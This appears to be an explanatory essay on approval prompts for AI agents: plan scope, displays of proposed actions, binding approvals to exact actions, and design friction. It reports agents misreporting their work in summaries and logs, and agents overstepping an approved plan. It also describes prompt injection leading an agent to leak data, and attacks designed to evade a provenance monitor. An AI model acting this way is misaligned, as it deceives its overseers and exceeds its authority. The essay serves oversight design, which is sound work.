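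The scope of an approved plan isn't always obvious, and a user who approves a plan to fix some code hasn't necessarily agreed to publish the result. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) considers an agent whose user has told it to "implement the following plan". The agent can edit a file that the planned change affects without asking again. It would need fresh permission to edit a file outside the plan, commit the changes (record them in the project's history) or push them to a shared copy.

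A plan can also become wrong while the agent stays within its scope. Felder and colleagues recommend renewed approval when a plan's scope changes or when the assumptions or evidence behind it change. In a few of the Reddit reports, agents kept following a plan after events had made it outdated, which Mittal and colleagues compare to "plan continuation error" in aviation research. For example, if the auditor writes halfway through the job to say that a colleague is taking over, the agent should ask again before sending anything, even though the original plan names the recipient.

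*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires the agent to ask the user about any unresolved choice with important consequences before doing work that depends on the answer. After a tool failure or a material change to the plan, the agent instead reviews its own work before reporting back. That review could come too late if the change involved an e-mail that has already been sent, and an agent that misjudges a change as immaterial may not review it at all.

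*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) takes a stricter approach for customer-service agents. Each confirmation covers one exact action, carried out once, and any change to the action or its consequences requires a new confirmation. This makes sense for a refund or a cancelled booking, but for a programming task with 200 file edits, it would bring back the prompts that approving the plan was supposed to remove.

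Rules for reopening a plan are easiest to enforce when the plan contains limits that a program can check. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before the agent starts, a person approves the objective, the method, the samples it may use and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. The system then checks every experiment against the approved plan without asking the person again.

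The plan for the invoices could similarly limit the agent to the specified months, the named auditor and one e-mail. A program could stop the agent and reopen the plan if any of these changed. "Summary totals only" would be much harder to enforce with a program. Steps that are each within the limits can also add up to something the user prohibited, as Hossain and colleagues point out. The user could therefore approve the plan for the work that is easy to undo, but approve the e-mail separately, after opening the attachment.

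## Showing a proposed action so that a person can judge it

In the invoice example, the prompt gives the user no reason to open report.csv. A better prompt could show where the file's contents came from. How well this works depends on what the prompt shows and how much effort it takes to read.

### What the reviewer needs to know

To judge a proposed action, the user needs to know what they originally asked for, exactly what the agent is about to do, what effect it will have, and which earlier steps matter. An e-mail confirmation that reads "Send report.csv to the auditor?" gives them only part of this. The user may have typed "summary totals only" an hour earlier, and the confirmation doesn't include that instruction.

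Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if a reviewer can recognise it from the action itself. Sending the file to a competitor would be a local violation, and a prompt that clearly showed the recipient would reveal it. The invoice leak is a cumulative violation. The agent is allowed to read the raw rows, write a file and e-mail the auditor, but together these steps do what the user prohibited.

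The researchers designed a display for such cases. It shows the user's instruction in their own words at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, the user can read a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can also open the recorded steps behind this statement. The statement doesn't cover whether the e-mail breaks the rule, so the user still has to judge that.

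The statement of which data went into a file can't come from the agent, because the agent may be following an attacker's instructions. Instead, a separate monitoring program records every tool call and tracks the data that goes into each file. Even a file that correctly contains only totals is derived from raw rows, so the record has to show whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. If part of the history is missing, the monitor marks the result as unknown instead of assuming that the action is safe. These checks help only if the action shown on the screen is the one that runs.

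### Commands, file changes and written summaries

Most prompts show much less, and many show only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts such uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of its 290 reports of agents mishandling files.

A command's name can also mislead people. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes a one-minute browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. Players most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", which sounds routine but ran a malicious script. Two thirds of them approved it, even though the game had printed the script above the prompt. Players were in a hurry and had nothing to lose, so people at work may do better.

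A list of file changes shows a command's effect instead of the command itself, but it can be too long to give a sense of the whole. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that draws a map of a program and marks the parts an agent has added, changed or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an app "more robust" and learned from a "-1" on the map's legend that the agent had also removed an audio warning. Another had asked for the code to be split into modules, saw no new ones on the map, and became suspicious before running the code.

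The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many problems the developers would have found without the map. It does suggest that more detail isn't always what people need. One developer was moving a project to a new database service and wanted to know which functions still used the old one, but the general map didn't show this clearly enough. A list of file changes wouldn't help someone judge a proposed e-mail, because sending it changes no files.

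A written summary is easier to read, but the agent usually writes it and can get it wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions of 23,247 proposed code changes with the changes themselves. About 1.7% of the descriptions clearly didn't match, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are rough, because the automatic score behind them missed about 45% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample and flagged some descriptions that did match. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their changes.

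When Gong and colleagues classified the full and partial mismatches by hand, they found that 45% described changes the agent hadn't made and 22% left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous in an approval prompt, because the user would be agreeing to something they didn't know about. The low overall mismatch rate also offers little reassurance about prompt injection attacks, because an attacker can instruct the agent what to write in the summary.

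People can overlook a problem even when they see the full content. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, had 300 people write a message and then compare it with an agent's version, which revealed more private information. In one scenario, the agent told a friend about another job candidate's traumatic experience. Of the participants, 48% preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Judged by participants' own later ratings, sending the agent's version in all those cases would have raised harmful disclosures from 15.7% to 55.0%.

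The researchers hadn't mentioned privacy before the comparison, and many participants chose by tone or wording. This is a good reason to put the user's restriction next to the content, because someone who has just reread "summary totals only" knows what to look for in the attachment.

### Four displays compared

Hossain and colleagues tested their display on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The first display, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the tool's exact inputs, and the third added the user's instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the researchers' own design, contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement of consequences.

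| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Connecting those facts in a statement lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The statement may therefore be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement, but found it almost as demanding as the log.

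People also refused more harmless requests with the fuller displays, so greater suspicion could explain some of the improvement. Signal detection theory can separate people's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (sensitivity, or d′) from their willingness to refuse (criterion). Calculated from the pooled rates, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.8 with the statement, so people did get better at telling the requests apart. Their criterion fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, which means they also became more willing to refuse.

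The statement didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and the researchers suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

All these catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Half the requests were harmful, so the low-prevalence effect was unlikely to occur, and 12 decisions are too few to cause much approval fatigue.

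### Finding an error in a long log

Logs of real tasks can be much longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its log lists each action with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

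In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

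The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps without revealing that the agent carried one out badly.

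In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this display with the ordinary log. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

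The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The increase in confidence is worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to keep checking. With so few participants, both the time saved and the extra confidence are uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes the possibility of no effect, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also do the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden differences in accuracy between the displays.

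The new display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reported meeting. The researchers placed the ticks by hand, but they followed the agent's account even when it was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the invoice example, a tick next to "summary totals only" could be worse than no display if it relied on the agent's account.

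### What people overlook while watching an agent

Watching an agent work gives people more context than a prompt, but it can also narrow their attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Their 22 participants did eight tasks on mock websites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

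The paper's text reports that supervision helped people avoid the dark pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its published rates show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. With supervision, the share of people who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%, but on a site that falsely implied users had to register, the share who avoided the dark pattern fell from 40% to 25%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the rates for individual tasks are rough.

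The agent may account for much of people's success in avoiding dark patterns while supervising it. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided each of those 11 at least 91% of the time, but avoided the five that Operator had left to the user between 25% and 82% of the time. However, the tasks with those five patterns were also the hardest for people working alone.

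Several participants looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed manipulative claims about others. Two checked only the browser tab Operator had opened. One participant said of the products Operator hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed Operator's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made its choices.

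Approval prompts can narrow attention in the same way. A prompt to buy a particular product encourages the user to check that product, but the agent's mistake may be that it ignored a better one. One participant wanted to see the top three choices before deciding. That would help with purchases, but the user would have to assess three products instead of one.

### What a fuller display costs, and when people rely on it too much

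The burden of a fuller display depends on how often people see it. Suppose an agent raises 1,000 prompts in a month, five of them dangerous, and people perform as they did in the 80-person study. With the plain prompt, they would catch about 2.3 of the dangerous actions and spend 4.5 hours deciding. With the statement of consequences, they would catch about 3.8 but spend 9.2 hours, and would refuse about 141 harmless requests instead of 83. Catching 1.5 more dangerous actions would take nearly five extra hours. That might be worthwhile when the actions affect customer data, but not when they affect files that are easy to replace.

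If only 50 of the requests send data outside the company, using the fuller display just for those would add about 14 minutes a month. But people may miss a danger in one of the other 950.

The monitor that tracks the files' history can also block actions itself. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. When the monitor blocked everything it flagged or couldn't judge, one agent caused harm in six of 120 attacks, down from 52. The agent still completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104.

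These results come from scripted tests with two small models. The monitor normally caught 86% of cumulative violations, but only 75% when attacks were designed to evade it and 64% when some of its records were missing.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a statement of consequences instead of checking it. Their experiment couldn't measure this risk because the statements were correct, and they recommend testing people with deliberately wrong or incomplete ones. If the monitor missed the raw rows in report.csv, the user might see a reassuring statement where they had learned to find warnings. Links to the evidence would help only if the user opened them.

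Users are more likely to check a statement if doing so takes very little effort. For example, the prompt could show the first few rows of report.csv below the statement. The user could then see whether those rows were totals, even if the monitor had recorded the file's history incorrectly. However, an attacker could hide the raw data further down the file.

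## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An approval protects the user only if the program carries out the action they saw. Suppose the user opens report.csv, sees only totals and approves e-mailing it to the auditor. If the agent rewrites the file before sending it, the auditor receives a version the user never checked. Designers of digital signatures have worked on the same problem since the 1990s.

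### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a document and a secret key. If anyone changes a single character of the document, the signature no longer matches. The signature identifies the document, but it doesn't prove what the signer saw on the screen. In 1998 Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic named the missing condition "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, this means the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and they can sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

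The principle "what you see is what you sign" can't be satisfied literally. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that people never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them. For example, a spreadsheet preview might show the first sheet while the signature also covers raw data on the second.

Lioy and colleagues ask only that the display and the signing device receive exactly the same bits, and that the document mean the same to the signer as to anyone who later checks the signature, even if it looks different. A poorly printed fax of an order is still valid if the recipient can read all of it without ambiguity. With an approval prompt, the user's understanding has to match what the mail server, shop or operating system will actually do.

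### Payment codes and trusted screens

Banks apply the principle when a customer confirms an online payment with a code or an app. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires these confirmations to use dynamic linking, which it covers in its chapter on *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either one makes the code invalid. A criminal who intercepts the code for a €40 payment to a bookshop therefore can't use it to send €4,000 to their own account.

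The bank also has to protect the displayed details from tampering. Otherwise the payer could see the bookshop's name while the code authorised a payment to the criminal.

A code protects only the details it is tied to. If a customer confirms several payments at once, the code must be specific to their total and to the payees, but the rule doesn't require it to be tied to the amount each payee receives. If someone swapped the amounts of a €900 payment to one payee and a €100 payment to another, the code alone wouldn't reveal it.

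Owners of cryptocurrency often use a hardware wallet, a small device that stores their secret key and signs transactions. It has its own screen because an attacker may control the computer that prepared the transaction. According to the *Clear Signing overview* from Ledger, which makes these wallets, the screen should show what a transaction does, who receives what, and how much. If the wallet can't decode the transaction, the user has to approve unreadable data, which is known as blind signing. As Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) points out, the user is then essentially trusting the computer again, so the separate screen adds little protection.

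### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer from an offline wallet to an online one, but the approval gave attackers control of the offline wallet. Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

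The attackers had broken into the systems of Safe, which provided Bybit's wallet software. The MSMT, a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions against North Korea, reports that the attackers altered the software's interface. Bybit's authorised signers saw an internal transfer, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation likewise describes a "disguised malicious transaction".

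The wallet required approval from several people, but that didn't help when they relied on the same altered interface. A second approver is a much better safeguard if they check the request through a separate system.

It is less clear whether the signers could have noticed. Bybit later described them as totally deceived, and said outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. But in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, says the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the hardware wallet.

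Both accounts could be true. Bruikman (2026) notes in the Ethereum Foundation announcement *Clear Signing* that separate devices often display accurate information that is hard to interpret without technical expertise. Signers who checked the device might therefore not have recognised the danger.

The MSMT also describes the theft of $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024. The transaction needed four approvals, three from WazirX and one from an outside custody firm. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had compromised the three devices WazirX used to approve it. Security researchers suspect that attackers altered the underlying request, so the signers approved a change to the software controlling the wallet instead of a transfer.

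### Binding an approval to one action

An agent's display can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the agent. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, agents planned a trip, and one agent's log listed "click July 4th" for the start date while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. A wrong date is easy to correct before booking, but a user who read only the log would have had no reason to correct it. Mismatches between the log and the agent's actions were the most frequent agent error in the study, though newer agents may make fewer of them.

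To prevent such mismatches, the program that runs the agent can start by recording the exact action. For the invoice e-mail, the record would contain the tool, the auditor's full address, the subject, the message and the attachment. Hossain and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps such a record. They assume that an attacker can influence what the agent reads but can't tamper with the record or the gate that lets actions run. If an attacker could alter the record, a prompt that displayed it accurately could still show the wrong action.

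The program then builds the prompt from the record. A fixed template, such as "Send [file] to [address]", can make the record readable without relying on the agent to describe its own action. An agent that controls the whole desktop could still cover the prompt or press the approve button itself. Showing the prompt on the user's phone would avoid this if the details come from the record and the agent can't control the phone too.

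When the user approves, the program stores the approval with a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data does. The hash should cover the attachment's contents as well as its name, because report.csv keeps its name when its rows change. If the user edits the message before approving it, the hash has to cover the edited version.

Immediately before sending the e-mail, the program calculates the hash again and sends the e-mail only if the two hashes match. Otherwise, the approval no longer counts, and the program has to ask again. The new prompt should highlight what has changed, since a user who sees the same box twice may assume that the first click didn't register. As in the earlier design for customer-service agents, each approval should also work only once, so that the agent can't repeat an approved payment.

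Agent products don't always get this right, and Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the executed action can differ from the approved one.

Binding is harder when an agent works by clicking on web pages. An exact record of where the agent clicked on the screen may not include the date that the click selected. The program could instead read the dates from the booking page just before submitting it and put them in the prompt. In the travel example, the user would then have seen July 9th.

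### When the same command does something else

Even if a command stays the same after the user approves it, its effect can change before it runs. The agent may edit setup.py after the user has approved running it, or switch folders after the user has approved deleting everything in the current one. Even if the agent changes nothing, a shop may raise its price while a purchase prompt waits for an answer. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use" because something changes between the check and the use.

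The program can deal with some of these changes by including the surroundings in the hash.

| Action | What to include besides the command or tool | What could otherwise change |
|---|---|---|
| Send an e-mail | Full address, message and attachment contents | The agent rewrites the attachment |
| Buy something | Seller, item, quantity and total price | The shop raises the price |
| Run a script | Folder and contents of the script | The agent edits the script |
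| Delete files | Full path of every file | Someone adds a new file to the folder |

Another solution is for the program to copy report.csv when it shows the prompt. It could let the user open the copy, then attach that same copy to the e-mail. Later changes to the original wouldn't affect the e-mail, so the user wouldn't have to answer a second prompt. This works less well for deleting files, because the agent has to act on the originals.

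Binding an approval to too many details brings back approval fatigue. Suppose an agent edits a script 20 times while fixing a bug and runs it after each edit. The user gets 20 prompts if each approval covers only one version of the script. Approving the command regardless of the script's contents reduces that to one prompt, but the 19 later versions run without review. Like lasting permissions, this broader approval suits tests that can access only replaceable files.

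The European payment rules keep the burden small by binding the code to just the amount and the payee. When a business blocks money on a card in advance, as hotels often do for a deposit, the code is bound to the amount the payer agreed to have blocked. An agent could similarly ask the user to approve a purchase up to a fixed limit, so that a price rise of a few cents wouldn't require another prompt.

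A hash of the local files can't detect changes made elsewhere. A script may download more code from a website when it runs, or update remote records that a colleague has just edited. The prompt could at least warn the user that the script depends on outside data, so they don't assume they have approved one fixed result.

### A faithful display can still be unreadable

Binding an approval to a command guarantees that the approved command is the one that runs, but not that the user understood it. A program can record a command exactly, display it faithfully and run it unchanged while the user has no idea what the command does. The approval is then empty, much like blind signing with a hardware wallet.

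A readable description can help, but someone has to check that it is accurate. Ledger warns that a malicious program can publish a deceptive description of its functions. Simulating the transaction can also mislead, because a legitimate transfer between two blockchains can look like a total loss.

The standard Bruikman announced lets anyone contribute plain-language descriptions of what transactions do. Independent reviewers check the descriptions, and each wallet's maker decides which sources to trust. The descriptions accompany the transactions but are not part of them, so they can also cover older applications.

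Makers of agents could take a similar approach with common tools, such as those for sending e-mail or making payments. It would work much less well for a script the agent just wrote, because nobody has had time to review a description of it. The user would have to rely on the agent's description, use a separate model to explain the script, or read the code.

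## Making approval harder on purpose, from login requests to high-stakes actions

Even an accurate, readable prompt doesn't help someone who approves it without reading it. Some designers therefore make approval slower or harder, which researchers call design friction. For example, people may have to type something before the button works. The best-known case comes from login requests, where attackers learned to exploit single-tap approval.

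### Login requests that keep coming

Many companies require staff to confirm a login on their phones after entering a password. In the simplest version, the phone shows a request and the person taps "approve". An attacker who has the password still needs that tap, but every login attempt sends the phone another request. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the American cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who trigger hundreds of requests in a short time. Some people approve one by accident or to stop the notifications, while others assume one must be genuine.

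In September 2022 an attacker got into Uber's systems this way. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web, after malware had infected the contractor's own device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and the approval requests kept the attacker out until the contractor accepted one. The attacker went on to reach other employees' accounts, gained wider access to internal tools, and apparently downloaded some internal messages and invoice information. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps or its databases of card numbers and trips.

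Attackers don't always need to wear people down. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported that about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. At that rate, if an attacker has the passwords of 300 employees and sends each of them one request, there is a 95% chance that at least one accepts, assuming they decide independently.

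### Number matching and its limits

With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the person has to type into the app on their phone. If an attacker started the login, the person can't see that screen, so they don't know the number and can't approve the request with a reflex tap. Sending more requests doesn't help the attacker, because each one has a new number.

Weinert reports that number matching eliminated these attacks in studies of Microsoft's customers when requests also showed where the login came from and which app it was for. He doesn't say how many customers or attacks the studies covered, and he was promoting a Microsoft product. Because the studies combined the two changes, they don't show how much number matching achieved by itself. The result is still plausible, because number matching doesn't depend on people staying alert. Microsoft later made it standard for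 these requests, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

In July 2025, NIST, the American standards agency, finalized its draft *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024). The section on *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* rules out asking people to compare two codes and tap "approve", because they can approve without comparing. Instead, they must transfer the code from one device to the other. Choosing it from a short list isn't enough, since a random tap on a list of three would be right a third of the time. NIST requires codes of at least six digits, whereas Weinert described two-digit codes. It also recommends limiting the number of requests a phone receives.

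Number matching can still fail if an attacker can communicate with the user. Suppose the user enters their password on a fake login page. The attacker enters it on the real page and copies the number shown there to the fake page. The user then types the correct number into the app and lets the attacker in.

CISA therefore treats number matching as an interim measure and prefers login methods that resist phishing. A security key, for example, compares the site's address with the real one, a check people tend to skip, so it won't work on a fake page even if the user is fooled.

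CISA also tells companies to investigate refused requests, because a refusal may mean that someone has stolen the password. A dangerous request from an agent may likewise be a sign of prompt injection. If the user refuses it and the agent tries another approach, the malicious instructions may go unnoticed. It would be safer to pause the task until someone has checked what the agent read.

### What would number matching look like for an agent?

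Adding a number to an agent's approval prompt would achieve much less than it does in a login, where it helps show that the person approving the request is the one who started it. An agent's user normally did start the task, and if the number appeared beside the approval button, copying it wouldn't show that they had reviewed the request.

A better equivalent would ask the user for something they know that the prompt hasn't shown yet. Before a payment, the program could ask who should be paid and roughly how much, then compare the answers with the recorded action. If the agent had confused two contacts with the same surname, the user would type the right name and the program would stop the payment.

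Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This also leaves a record for later audits, but they haven't tested the proposal. In the invoice example, the program could display the question "What should the auditor receive?" before showing the e-mail. Typing "summary totals only" would remind the user what to look for in the attachment.

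### Forcing people to look at the key detail

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a dialog could force people to notice its most important line. In the first experiment, 2,277 people recruited online thought they were reviewing games. One site appeared to need a plug-in from Microsoft, and a dialog let them choose whether to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others.

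With an ordinary dialog box, people installed the software about as often from the false publisher as from the real one. Other designs in the study disabled the install button until the person had waited or done something, such as retyping the publisher's name, but refusing never took extra effort.

In a second experiment, with 573 people, the request was for permission to store a website cookie or, in the suspicious version, to access all the user's files. The table shows how many agreed to each.

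| Design | False publisher | Real publisher | Access to all files | Website cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Highlighting and a 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Highlighting and a 10-second delay | not tested | not tested | 19% | 24% |
| Retyping the key line | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

In the first experiment, both the delay and retyping cut suspicious installations by about half and hardly affected harmless ones. In the second, they also led many people to refuse the harmless request. People's ability to tell the two permission requests apart (d′, calculated from these rates) was about 0.2 with the ordinary box, 0.2 to 0.3 with the delays, and 0.7 with retyping. The delays therefore seem to have made people refuse more often without making them much better at spotting the dangerous request.

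In the second experiment, the groups that saw the delays or retyped a line had only about 30 people each, so these differences are uncertain. Only retyping was significantly better than the ordinary box, and only when the researchers left out people who had knowingly granted the dangerous permission.

Making people look doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Of the 31 people who retyped the false publisher's name and still installed the software, 23 could later pick that name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the false name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

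The third experiment, mentioned earlier as evidence of habituation, also tested the designs after many repetitions. Participants had five minutes to answer as many boxes as they could, and at first the only answer they could give was "yes". Halfway through, a line showing how many boxes they had answered was replaced by an instruction to press "no" to finish early. Only 14% of people noticed the change at once with the ordinary box, compared with 44% to 74% with the designs that forced a delay or an action. Retyping worked best. At most 20% noticed the change with a bright yellow background, although that design had done well in the first experiment.

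All these participants had seen many boxes before the change, so the experiment couldn't show whether repetition had weakened each design. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that saw fewer boxes. With the ordinary box, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the other designs also weakened, but the two that made people interact with the changed text did not. That is good evidence for making people act on the key detail instead of just waiting. But these artificial tasks can't show what happens when someone retypes a name every day for six months.

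The researchers also knew in advance which line would matter. With an agent, the problem may be the recipient in one request and the attachment in the next. Making the user retype the auditor's address could draw their attention away from report.csv.

### Making people think before they accept

Someone can look at the right detail and still accept an AI's suggestion without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to prevent this in a study of 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested an answer, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing.

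Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
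| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately, but still worse than they would have done without the AI. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference, which suggests that people also rejected some good suggestions. Rejecting good suggestions matters more with agents, because a much larger share of their requests are harmless. The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

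Forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the high scorers also clearly improved at choosing the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The high scorers, who benefited more, trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones.

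Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether asking people questions about an AI's plan for a writing task reduced overreliance. Some of the 214 participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions alone reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't add to people's mental load. Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that chose its questions by user ratings could pick the less effective one.

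Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. This didn't offset the harm from the AI's errors, and people relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first. The researchers suggest people were compensating for the extra effort. If so, adding friction to one kind of approval prompt could make people less careful with the rest.

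### Which failure each kind of friction addresses

The main kinds of friction suit different problems.

| Friction | Where it can help | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the name of the thing to be deleted | The person clicks by reflex, or the agent has chosen the wrong target | The name is right but the contents are not what the person expects |
| A waiting period | The person answers too quickly or wants to take back a click | The person looks away until the button works |
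| A question about the action | The person has read the request but not thought about it | The person lacks the deciding fact or gives a stock answer |
| A second approver | The first person is in a hurry or wants the work done | Both rely on the same wrong display, or each expects the other to check |

Typing a name is most useful when two targets are easy to confuse. Someone who has to type "customers-live" may realise they meant to delete "customers-test". Typing the name wouldn't help with a command to run setup.py, because the person could type it without knowing what the script does.

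A delay before the approve button works gives the person time to read, though forced delays have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. If the program instead waits ten seconds after approval before acting, the person can cancel a click they immediately regret. The cancel option resembles the correction key that helped people in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, and the wait doesn't hold up someone who has moved on to other work.

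A question works best if its answer depends on the action. "Are you sure?" always has the same answer, so people can learn to give it without reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. For the invoice e-mail, a good answer would be that report.csv contains only totals, which the user could then check. But a program can't easily tell a thoughtful answer from a careless one, and someone who doesn't understand the request may be unable to identify the assumption.

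Only a second approver adds another person's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the approval, which could help when the first person is under pressure to finish. The protection a second approver adds depends on how carefully both people look. If each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch only about 25%. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, as the approvers' mistakes did at Bybit.

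None of these experiments tested typed confirmation or a second approver on an agent's dangerous commands, so the evidence for using them there is indirect. The closest test is *Are You Sure?*, where an interrupting dialog helped some people notice that their agent was under attack.

### Why friction has to be rare

Suppose friction adds ten seconds to each approval prompt. Someone who gets 200 prompts a day would spend about 33 more minutes a day on them, or 11 hours over 20 working days. Someone who gets two a day would spend 20 more seconds a day, or less than seven minutes over the same period.

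Many people would turn off the prompts before they spent 11 hours answering them. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that ran with automatic approval. Users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Making every prompt harder to approve would probably lead more people to use automatic approval.

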